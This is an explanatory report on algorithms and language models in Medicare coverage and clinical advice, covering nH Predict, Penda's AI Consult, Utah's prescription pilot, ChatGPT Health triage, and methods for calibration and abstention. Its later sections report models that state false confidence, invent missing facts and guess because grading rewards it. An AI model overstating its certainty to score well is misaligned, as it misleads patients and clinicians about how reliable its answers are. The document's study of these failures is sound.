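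The 95% reversal rate is still damaging because the insurers themselves almost always disagreed with their first decision when they reviewed it. NaviHealth handled half of the nursing home requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves, and the insurers reversed 97% of NaviHealth's denials on appeal. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, calls the inspector general's report flawed, according to an article by Connole.

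None of this measures nH Predict's accuracy, however. The federal figures cover admission to nursing homes, whereas the lawsuit is largely about when payment stops. Two current or former employees told STAT that naviHealth had also used the program to screen admissions but stopped in mid-2023, a year before the month the inspector general examined.

### The 1% target

Ross and Herman obtained documents setting out how naviHealth judged its case managers. In 2022, each case manager was supposed to keep their patients' total days in nursing homes within 3% of the program's projections. For 2023, the limit was less than 1%. Because the limit applied to the total, one patient could stay longer than projected if others left early.

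If a case manager has 27 patients, as one of STAT's sources did, and each has a projection of 17 days, the total is 459 days and the target allows fewer than five more. A single patient who needs an extra week uses up the whole allowance.

Better projections would not have solved the problem either. If they were exactly right on average, and individual stays varied around them with a standard deviation of 8 days, the total for 27 patients would have a standard deviation of about 42 days (8 × √27). A case manager who let every patient stay as long as necessary would then miss the target nearly half the time. Over a year with 400 patients, the chance of missing it would still be about one in three. The case manager could meet the target reliably only by sending some people home early.

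UnitedHealth said naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or give employees incentives to use it that way. It said medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson didn't dispute that the target existed, but described it as one of several measures based on company-wide data and said nobody applied it to an individual patient's care. Former case managers described the target differently. Amber Lynch, whom naviHealth fired in 2023, said her supervisors focused on it intently. She had also missed paperwork deadlines.

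This target applied to the case managers, not to the doctors who made the final decisions, but the doctors depended on case managers to assemble the records and argue for more time. If the former employees are right, a case manager who thought a projection was wrong had a strong reason not to say so, and the doctors never learned how uncertain the program's projections were. According to a training document, when a nursing home objected that a patient wasn't safe to leave, case managers were to point out that the projection came from similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the aim was to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

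Some evidence from outside STAT supports its reporting. In July 2026 two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to UnitedHealthcare about its denials. They cited the subcommittee's 2024 review of more than 280,000 pages from three large insurers, which found ways employees may have been pressured to follow machine-generated recommendations. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing home admission had also more than doubled in the two years after its parent bought naviHealth, though the timing alone doesn't show that software caused the increase.

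A target like this also makes the model's accuracy hard to judge. If staff work to end each stay on the projected date, actual stays will closely match the projections even when the projections are wrong about how long patients need care. NaviHealth could then compare the two and sincerely conclude that its program was very accurate.

### What Medicare requires

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to decide whether care is necessary "based on the circumstances of the specific individual", and may not rely on software that ignores those circumstances. The regulation Tunheim cites requires them to consider the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told STAT that a plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay. The prediction alone can't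 justify ending payment, and a qualified clinician must reassess the patient before the plan stops paying.

In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), before nH Predict existed, a judge held that nursing home patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need for therapy, and that blanket rules can't replace it. It is hard to tell whether an assessment was individual, because a doctor who reads the whole file and agrees with the projection leaves much the same record as one who reads only the projection. CMS can fine a plan or stop it from enrolling new members, but Ross and Herman report that the fines are usually small for an insurer and that enrolment bans are rare.

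Denial rates for people who already lived in nursing homes suggest that broad categories still affected decisions after the rule took effect. Until November 2023, naviHealth's frontline reviewers couldn't approve skilled care for most of these patients and had to send the requests to the company's doctors. Employees said the doctors nearly always refused. The company disputed that account and said the cases were complex. HHS OIG found that in June 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers and their contractors denied 40% of nursing home residents' requests and 11% of everyone else's. Residents already get some care where they live, which may justify part of the gap. OIG recommended that CMS find out how much, and CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation.

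### WISeR brings prior authorisation to traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare has mostly paid for care without requiring approval first. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six companies use AI to help review requests for treatments that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. The pilot doesn't cover emergencies or care that requires a hospital stay, and it doesn't project how long anyone will need care. A provider can skip the request, but then faces a review before Medicare pays.

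Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports that only a licensed clinician can recommend against payment. Cohere Health, the company for Texas, says it uses its technology to automate approvals and never to deny care. If so, the software handles the easy cases and refers the rest, rather like Vara's scan reader. Federal and company officials in Texas estimated that 62% of requests were approved at the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. The same newsletter relays an Ohio urology group's estimate that requests took two weeks instead of the planned 72 hours, so patients whose requests are referred could wait a long time in pain.

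The companies earn a share of the money that denials save. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry they’ll lose* (2026) reports that CMS will penalise them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates. The penalty for high appeal rates is weak protection if most patients never appeal, because a company can then wrongly deny care and still keep its appeal rate low. CMS would have to check a sample of unappealed denials to find those mistakes.

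CMS has found other kinds of problems. In the pilot's first three months, it asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to correct problems such as delays and technical failures, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing the agency (TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*). In June the House Appropriations Committee voted to bar CMS from spending money on the pilot (National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026)). The pilot was still running in the autumn.

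The prior authorization pilot has reduced treatment in the six states where it runs. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared those states with the rest of the country before the launch and for six months after it. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they can't yet tell whether the care patients didn't receive was wasteful or necessary. Some doctors may have stopped requesting approval, which would leave their patients with no denial to appeal.

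## Language models that advise on diagnosis and treatment

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing home, and Epic's model estimates the risk of sepsis. Neither can do anything else. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next, and it will answer almost any question that a doctor or patient types. It has no fixed list of inputs either. If a nurse writes that a patient can't tolerate painkillers, that fact can affect the answer even though no form has a field for it.

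This flexibility makes calibration and abstention harder to define. Nobody can say exactly which patients the model covers, because there is no list of past patients to compare a new one with. An answer such as "this is probably a viral infection" also gives no probability to check against outcomes. Clinics already use generative AI, although American bank supervisors left it out of their 2026 guidance.

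### Three ways to measure a model's doubt

The simplest way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask it to rate its confidence in each answer. Researchers then group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its share of correct answers. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. Suppose a model answers 80 questions with 90% confidence and gets 85% of them right, and answers 20 questions with 60% confidence and gets 70% right. The gaps are 5 and 10 percentage points, so the error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 points, or 0.06.

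Results on medical exams are mixed. Diniz, Yokoe and colleagues report a calibration error of only 0.023 for Claude Opus 4 in *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams*. But, as with risk scores, good calibration doesn't show that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

GPT-4o, an older model, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 on two Polish specialist exams. In *Performance of the ChatGPT-4o Language Model in Solving the Ophthalmology Specialization Exam*, the ratings were higher for correct answers. In *Comparison of GPT-4o With Human Performance*, which covers vascular surgery, the ratings had almost no relation to accuracy, and the reported statistics imply an AUC of about 0.5.

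Stated confidence was nearly useless in a more recent test. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked for a confidence rating with each judgment of how urgently a person needed help. Of the 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were high, and so were the ratings for all 23 emergencies that a chatbot judged less urgent. A clinic that referred every answer without a "high" rating would have sent about 73 answers to a doctor and caught none of the 23 mistakes.

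Another signal is the probability the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in its answer. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probability of each answer letter. This works less well in ordinary prose, because the probability is split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction".

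The probability a model gives to an answer letter such as "B" may reflect the medical content of a case less than it seems to. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) examined the internal activity of models with public weights. Patterns of activity linked to medical content appeared while the models processed the patient's story, but not when they chose a letter.

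Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times. If nine out of ten answers agree, they treat the confidence as 90%. But repeating identical wording can hide how unstable an answer is. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 sets of medical questions. On one small set, Grok 4's score varied by 11 percentage points when the researchers shuffled the answer options, but by only 2 points when they repeated the questions with the order unchanged. For GPT-5.1 the figures were 5 and 3. These figures measure variation in overall scores, not agreement on single questions, but they suggest that a fair test of consistency should also vary how the question is presented. *Medmarks* also found that models tended to write more before a wrong answer than before a right one, so unusually long reasoning may be a warning sign.

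### Penda Health's second reader

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), checks the clinician's notes for mistakes during the visit. Each time the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model that newer ones have since replaced. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns, and yellow is a warning that the clinician may choose to open. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge but can do so without changing the decision.

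From January 30 to April 18, 2025, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics could see the alerts. The tool ran silently for the others. The paper's total is 39,849 visits, but the totals for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which group a visit belonged to, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table shows the results for the main period, which began in March, and how often the doctors found an error after each final colour.

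| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors with alerts | Errors after red | Errors after yellow | Errors after green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests ordered | 10% | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 13% | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

These relative reductions imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%. In a follow-up call eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the call, and the study was too small to detect a difference of this size.

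The doctors judged the care from the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones. A fuller note can make the same care look better, which might explain part of the large improvement in history-taking. Fuller notes are a less convincing explanation for the fall in wrong prescriptions that the doctors also found. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

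The colours ranked visits in the right order for history, diagnosis and treatment, but carried almost no information about tests ordered. Doctors judged that a third of the treatment plans with a green result contained an error. AI Consult has no colour for "can't tell", but Penda instructed the model to show red when a patient's vital signs were missing. This is a fixed rule about missing data, like the one FICO applies to thin credit files.

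At first, clinicians who could see the red alerts left nearly as many unresolved as clinicians who couldn't. Penda then coached them and showed each one how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red alert still in place fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. This measure rewards agreement with the model even when the model is wrong, so it has some of the same weakness as naviHealth's 1% target. But ignoring the alerts can be dangerous too. The safety reports include one death in each group, and the model had raised red alerts in both cases. The clinician in the non-AI group couldn't see them, and it is unclear whether the clinician in the AI group saw them.

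### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

AI Consult comments on a clinician's decision, while a pilot in Utah aims to have the software make the decision. The state launched the pilot in January 2026 with the company Doctronic, whose AI may renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The AI can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it. State rules prohibit the AI from handling controlled substances, changing a treatment or starting a new one.

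The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how Doctronic's chatbot renews prescriptions. After the patient confirms their identity on a website, the chatbot asks about their medicines and medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a local pharmacy. If the request needs more attention, it passes the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. The list of drugs and the ban on new treatments give the model a defined scope, which language models normally lack, so the handling of cases outside that scope doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

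The plan was for doctors to review the first 250 patients. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that after Utah's medical licensing board asked the state's AI office to suspend the pilot, the office said every recommendation goes to a doctor during this first phase.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor as needing more attention. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals out of 1,000 requests, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of them. Without a doctor's review, those 65 would have gone to the pharmacy. Some of the disagreements may have been minor, but the reviewers worked for Doctronic and saw the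 AI's recommendation before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree. The sample was small, and the state has begun an independent review.

The AI can also go wrong because it lacks information. A patient may not know that a recent blood test showed failing kidneys, and the pharmacy database won't show it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether to require that the AI have access to the patient's health record. It compared the benefits of access with the information doctors usually have when they renew a prescription. This is the right comparison, because a busy doctor may not look at the full record either.

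### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which patients can ask for advice without a clinician or a state regulator involved. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test by researchers at Mount Sinai in New York of its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently a person should seek care. Clinicians wrote 60 patient descriptions, and the researchers presented each one under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses.

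ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but it recommended care that was not urgent enough for 52% of the emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. It also recommended more urgent care than necessary for 64.8% of the people who had no urgent problem, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026). A system that hedges might err towards the middle in this way, but it still gives a judgement instead of abstaining, so someone told to book an appointment this week has no reason to suspect that it was unsure.

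epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high when the case description played down the symptoms. If 10% of responses would otherwise have been less urgent, this would raise the share to 57%. Digital Health Insights describes a patient with signs of early respiratory failure, for whom ChatGPT Health described the danger in its explanation but advised waiting.

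*Evaluation format* objects that the test was more like an exam than a conversation. ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four letters, use only the information in the message and give a numerical confidence score. It could not ask clarifying questions, which are the most natural way for a chatbot to hold off on a judgment. A doctor who can't tell whether chest pain is serious will ask when it began. The 52% therefore measures forced choices on a single message, and the failure rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

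But the forced choice probably isn't the whole explanation. The 15 chatbots in the psychiatric study also had to choose one of four levels based on a single message, and they underestimated only 23 emergencies. Those messages contained every fact needed for the right answer, and the prompt defined the levels. This is only weak evidence because the two tests cover different illnesses, but it suggests that missing or misleading information causes more errors than the forced choice does.

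Mass General Brigham tested 21 models on 29 cases, revealing each case in stages. With complete information, the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But they failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, according to Medical Economics. They were weakest at this when information was lacking, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*. Doctors use this list to keep other possibilities open, so a model that is poor at producing it may settle on one answer too early.

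### Revising a judgment on new evidence

Script concordance tests measure how well doctors judge the effect of a new fact on a possible diagnosis or treatment. A question might describe a patient with chest pain, offer a clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis, and then add that the patient has just taken a long flight. The doctor rates how much more or less likely the clot has become. The score depends on how a panel of experts answered the same question. Under the usual scoring, if six of ten experts choose "somewhat more likely" and three choose "no change", the first answer earns a full point and the second earns half.

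McCoy and colleagues gave 750 such questions to ten language models in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored 67.8%, GPT-4o 63.9%, o1-preview 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The better models matched medical students on several of the exams but did not match senior residents or fully qualified doctors. They chose extreme ratings too often, and often treated a new fact as relevant when it should have changed nothing.

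Models trained to reason step by step were especially prone to giving strong answers. Yet o3, which had that training, scored highest, so reasoning can't be the only cause. The test also measures agreement with experts, not with what happened to patients. If the experts underreact to new evidence, a model that updates correctly will lose points.

All of these models are now out of date. Warner and colleagues included the public questions in their 2026 suite, which covers Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2. Those newer models ranked well overall, but the ranking combines many kinds of question, so it doesn't show whether newer models still overreact to new facts.

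### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

Some questions have no good answer, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the owner hasn't stated its weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack a key detail, others rest on a false premise, and others concern events after the model's training. A response counts as an abstention if it asks for the detail, points out the problem or admits uncertainty. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

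No model did well on every set of questions. On MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing information, recall was close to zero. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models from which their developers had built them. The reasoning models solved more of the answerable problems, but they often invented the missing facts in unanswerable ones.

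The models' written reasoning did contain more doubt, but they still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models' internal activity reflected whether a problem was solvable, even when their answers didn't. If so, the models have some of the information they need to abstain, but their training doesn't get them to use it. A simple instruction listing when to hold back improved abstention without many more needless refusals, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

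The models in AbstentionBench include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the finding on reasoning is based mainly on two open models from early 2025. That finding is best read as a warning about a training method, not a description of current products.

The benchmark *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested small Qwen3 models on medical questions. When the 14-billion-parameter model could abstain, it did so on 22% of questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.8% to 37.2%. If those accuracy figures count abstentions as wrong answers, the model was right on about 48% of the questions it answered, no better than when it had to answer everything. It was apparently not abstaining on the questions it was most likely to get wrong. With a few worked examples in the prompt, it abstained on only 1%, so its abstention rate depended heavily on how the researchers set up the question.

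### Why grading can reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because of how developers grade them. They say that some false statements are bound to arise in early training, when a model has no way to tell them from true ones. The guessing then persists because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that work this way.

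Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and both answer 60 of them correctly with high confidence. On each of the other 40, a guess has a 20% chance of being right. If one model abstains on those 40 and the other guesses, the first scores 60 and the second scores 68 on average. The second looks better, although it has given about 32 wrong answers.

The remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in advance. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the expected score from answering is

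p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering raises the expected score only above that level of confidence. The marking scheme thus applies Chow's rule. At t = 0.75, each error loses 3 points, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2. The guessing model would score 68 − 96 = −28, and the cautious one would still score 60.

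AbstentionBench offers some support for this explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues followed one open model through each stage of training and found that abstention got worse after the stage that rewarded only correct answers. But on questions with missing context, the sharpest fall came earlier, when the model was learning to imitate example answers. They suggest that the examples contained too few questions of that kind, a problem that changing how answers are scored would not fix. *On the Fundamental Limits* attributes the problem partly to training on human feedback, which can reward confident answers whether or not they are right.

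Like Chow's rule, a penalty works only if the model's confidence is accurate, so a threshold of 75% would probably not have prevented the psychiatric chatbots' mistakes. Developers might improve calibration by using the penalty in training as well as in tests, but a single threshold would still not reward a model for distinguishing 76% confidence from 99%.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method for training a model to state how likely its answer is to be right. The model gives an answer and a confidence, then loses points equal to the squared difference between that confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). This penalty is called the Brier score. If the true chance of being right is 60%, the average penalty is 0.40 when the model claims 100% and 0.24, the lowest possible, when it claims 60%. The method improved both accuracy and calibration.

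Neither method determines how cautious a medical model should be. That depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and, as in the Thai eye clinics, on whether the patient has anyone else to ask.

### Guidelines that change after training

Medical guidelines keep changing after a model's training data end. Suppose a new guideline halves the recommended dose of a drug. A model trained earlier saw the old dose in hundreds of documents, so it may state that dose with high confidence, give it a high token probability and repeat it all ten times it is asked. None of these three signals of doubt would then reveal the error. This is conditional shift, because the same facts about a patient now call for a different answer.

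AbstentionBench includes non-medical questions whose answers changed after a model was trained. Models that were more accurate on the answerable questions in that set tended to abstain less often on the outdated ones. Models that have learned the old facts better may be worse at detecting that those facts are outdated.

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software finds current documents and adds them to the prompt. A hospital can then replace a guideline without retraining the model. Penda used a simple version of this, including a summary of Kenyan guidelines in its instructions to GPT-4o. Korom and colleagues thought this helped, but some clinicians still asked for up-to-date Kenyan guidelines on meningitis, heart attacks and pregnancy. The trial compared clinicians with and without the tool but did not test the tool without the guidelines, so the size of any benefit from including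 them is unknown. A direct test would ask the model medical questions whose answers had changed since its training, with and without the new guideline in the prompt.

Retrieval can also fail if the software finds an old version of the guideline, or if the new version doesn't cover a patient with several illnesses. The model itself may change too. Penda designed AI Consult to work with any model, but it adjusted the instructions until GPT-4o gave a workable number of red alerts. Another model might give many more or far fewer on the same notes. Penda could check this before switching by running the new model in the silent mode it used for the comparison group.

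## Methods for recalibrating and for declining to decide

A silent trial like Penda Health's can show how many alerts a new model would raise, but only outcomes can show whether a model's probabilities are right. Every method for keeping a system calibrated therefore depends on how soon outcomes are known, and for which people. Methods for declining to decide can be used before a case's outcome is known, but most set their thresholds using past cases with known outcomes.

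### Recalibrating on recent outcomes

To recalibrate a model, a developer compares its recent predictions with what happened and fits a correction. Sometimes one number is enough, as when a lender multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor after a change in the base rate. Temperature scaling also uses a single number. For a yes-or-no question, it divides the logarithm of the odds by a "temperature" fitted to cases with known answers. At a temperature of 2, a predicted 95% becomes 81% and 5% becomes 19%, so the more likely answer stays the same but its probability is lower.

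Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested recalibration on language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the topic of a customer's message. Across nine test sets that differed from the training data, the smaller model had an average calibration error of 0.289. Retraining on ordinary examples cut this to 0.126, and temperature scaling cut it further to 0.087. This was still higher than the error on familiar tasks, which was 0.018.

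A more detailed correction needs more outcomes. If the true default rate at some score is 15%, a lender that estimates it from 400 finished loans has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The lender can then tell 15% from 10%, but not reliably from 12%. Separate corrections for nurses, drivers and builders would each need hundreds of finished loans.

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts after every case. It applies to systems that give a range instead of a single figure, such as 9 to 25 days in a nursing home, and it widens or narrows the range by the rule

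α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here α is the target error rate, say 10% of ranges missing the true value, and α(t) is the error rate used to set the range for case t. The term err(t) is 1 if that range missed the true value and 0 if it contained it, while γ sets the size of each adjustment. Suppose α(t) is 0.10 and γ is 0.05. After a miss, the rate for the next case is 0.10 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.055, which gives a wider range. After a hit, it is 0.105, which gives a slightly narrower one. Nine hits offset one miss, which keeps the error rate near 10%.

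Adding up the adjustments shows that the average error rate must approach α however the cases change, as long as the system gives an unlimited range whenever α(t) falls to zero and an empty one whenever it reaches 1. With these settings, the average is within two percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases. This guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the system could miss far too often in January and offset those errors with uselessly wide ranges in March.

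The rule also needs err(t) for each case, which can't be calculated until the outcome is known. Loan outcomes take months or years to appear, and the outcomes that refused applicants and detained defendants would have had are never observed. Any correction would therefore come late and reflect only the people who were approved or released.

### Selective prediction and learning to defer

In selective prediction, a system decides only the cases where its confidence passes a threshold. If it decides 80% of cases (its coverage) and gets 5% of those wrong (its selective risk), someone else decides the other 200 of every 1,000. Suppose the system would have got 50 of those 200 wrong. A reviewer who gets 30 wrong prevents 20 errors, while a reviewer who gets 60 wrong adds 10. The selective risk is 5% with either reviewer because it counts only errors in the cases the system decides.

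A stricter threshold doesn't always make the remaining answers better. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026), a preprint from the company Haske Labs, proves that accuracy rises with every increase in the threshold only if the answers dropped are never more accurate, on average, than the answers kept. Doku acknowledges that the proof is simple, but the tests of when the condition fails are more useful.

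In one of these tests, a system predicted film ratings and measured its confidence by the number of earlier ratings it had to work from. For people who were new to the system, dropping the least confident quarter of predictions cut the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. When the system predicted later ratings from earlier ones, dropping the least confident 10% reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping 25% raised it to 1.035, which is worse than answering everything. The number of earlier ratings doesn't show whether they are still relevant. A credit score that treated a long credit file as a reliable one would have had the same weakness during forbearance.

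Disagreement between models was a better signal. Doku trained five versions of the rating model from different random starting points and dropped the cases on which the versions disagreed most. The error fell from 1.024 to 1.001, with one small rise along the way.

Doku also assigned 10,000 hospital stays to 12 care pathways. Of the cases it answered, the software got 35% right when it had to answer all of them, 64% when it answered only the 23% it was most confident about, and 93% when it answered only 3%. At that last threshold, a hospital could automate about 300 cases but would have to sort the other 9,700 by hand.

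Learning to defer also models how likely the human is to be right on each case. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of being right about an applicant and the available loan officer has a 60% chance. Selective prediction with a 90% threshold would refer the case to the officer and probably make the decision worse, whereas learning to defer would leave it with the system. If the system has a 92% chance and the officer 98%, learning to defer would refer the case even though the system is above the threshold.

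To estimate how accurate human reviewers are, a developer needs their past decisions, along with outcomes that don't depend on what they decided. Courts have few such records, because no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Each reviewer also needs a separate estimate. Only about a tenth of the bail judges in the study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang improved on the algorithm when they overrode it, so a method that used a single estimate for all judges would defer too often to most of them. A reviewer who was accurate on ten files a day may also be less accurate on forty.

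### Conformal prediction with 99 past cases

Conformal prediction turns a single prediction into a range or a set of answers with a stated error rate. Suppose a program projects how long patients will need nursing care, and its owner wants a range that misses the true figure at most 10% of the time. The method has four steps:

1. Take 99 past patients who played no part in building the program. These are the calibration cases.
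2. For each one, record the gap between the projected and the actual number of days.
3. Sort the 99 gaps and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Say it is 8 days.
4. For a new patient with a projection of 17 days, report a range of 9 to 25 days.

If the new patient resembles the other 99, their gap is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the gaps are ranked by size. It so has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the true figure. This guarantee holds however bad the program is, because a worse program produces larger gaps and so wider ranges. With n calibration cases and a target error rate of α, the threshold is gap number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With only eight calibration patients and a 10% error rate, that would be the ninth gap, which doesn't exist, so the method can't give a finite range.

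For a yes-or-no outcome, the calibration score can be 1 minus the probability the model gave to what happened. If the 90th smallest score is 0.70, the set for a new applicant contains every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%. An applicant with a 12% risk of default gets the set "repay". One with a 40% risk gets "repay or default", and the lender can treat this as an abstention.

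The conformal guarantee covers the average over all cases, not each group. For example, if there are equal numbers of hip-fracture and stroke patients, ranges that contain the true value for 98% of the hip-fracture patients and 82% of the stroke patients meet a 90% target. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, found such gaps between groups on seven engineering datasets. Their target was 95%. When the mix of cases changed moderately, the simplest conformal method's ranges contained the true value 89% of the time on average, but only 79% of the time in the group with the lowest rate.

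Nor does the guarantee limit selective risk. Suppose a lender uses a 10% target for 1,000 applicants, and 600 of them get the set "repay or default", which can't be wrong. The method can still miss 100 times in total. If all the misses fall among the 400 applicants with a single answer, a quarter of those answers are wrong. Saeed and colleagues found high error rates of this kind when they compared three rules for deciding which questions a language model should answer. Each rule had a 10% target, and they ran 27 tests per model on data that differed from the training data:

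| Rule | Cases answered (smaller / larger model) | Errors among answers | Tests above 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest stated probability | 43% / 56% | 16.0% / 7.7% | 15 / 5 |
| Learned risk score | 38% / 56% | 6.4% / 4.8% | 5 / 3 |
| Conformal set with one answer | 54% / 74% | 24.5% / 12.1% | 14 / 9 |

The learned risk score combined several signs of doubt, including the gap between the two most likely options. For both this score and the highest stated probability, Saeed and colleagues tested candidate thresholds on cases with known answers and accepted one only if they could be 90% confident that its selective risk was below the target. Even with no errors, it takes 22 answered cases to show at that confidence level that the risk is below 10%, and 45 to show that it is below 5%. At a 5% target, their complete system stayed within the limit by declining nearly all the shifted cases,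 answering none with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one.

These tasks involved sorting text, not making decisions about people, but one result is a warning for language models in medicine. When the researchers removed the correct option from the list, leaving only wrong answers, the complete system still answered about 60% of the questions.

### What weighting can repair

If new cases differ from the calibration cases only in their mix, a developer can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new population. Each weight is the ratio that Ulichney and Coston use to correct for a changed population. With the correct weights, the average guarantee holds again.

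Weighting can also lead the system to abstain. The calibration cases up to the threshold must make up 90% of the total weight, which includes the new case's own weight. If 99 calibration patients and the new patient each have a weight of 1, the threshold is the 90th gap, as before. If the new patient belongs to a group that has become much more common and has a weight of 20, the total is 119, and 90% of that is about 107. The calibration patients' combined weight is only 99, so the method gives an unlimited range, which amounts to an abstention. In this example, that happens whenever the new patient's weight is above 11.

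Lawal and colleagues tested how well this works on tasks such as predicting the strength of concrete older than any the models had seen, the output of a power plant in hotter weather, and the remaining life of engines with a new kind of fault. On data like the training data, every conformal method's ranges contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time. Under the severe shifts, that fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave a range. The weighted method mostly stayed near 95% on the cases it answered, but it abstained on 85% of cases overall and on 98% where the new cases lay outside the range of the training data. On concrete, it answered only 3% of cases, and a third of those ranges missed the true value.

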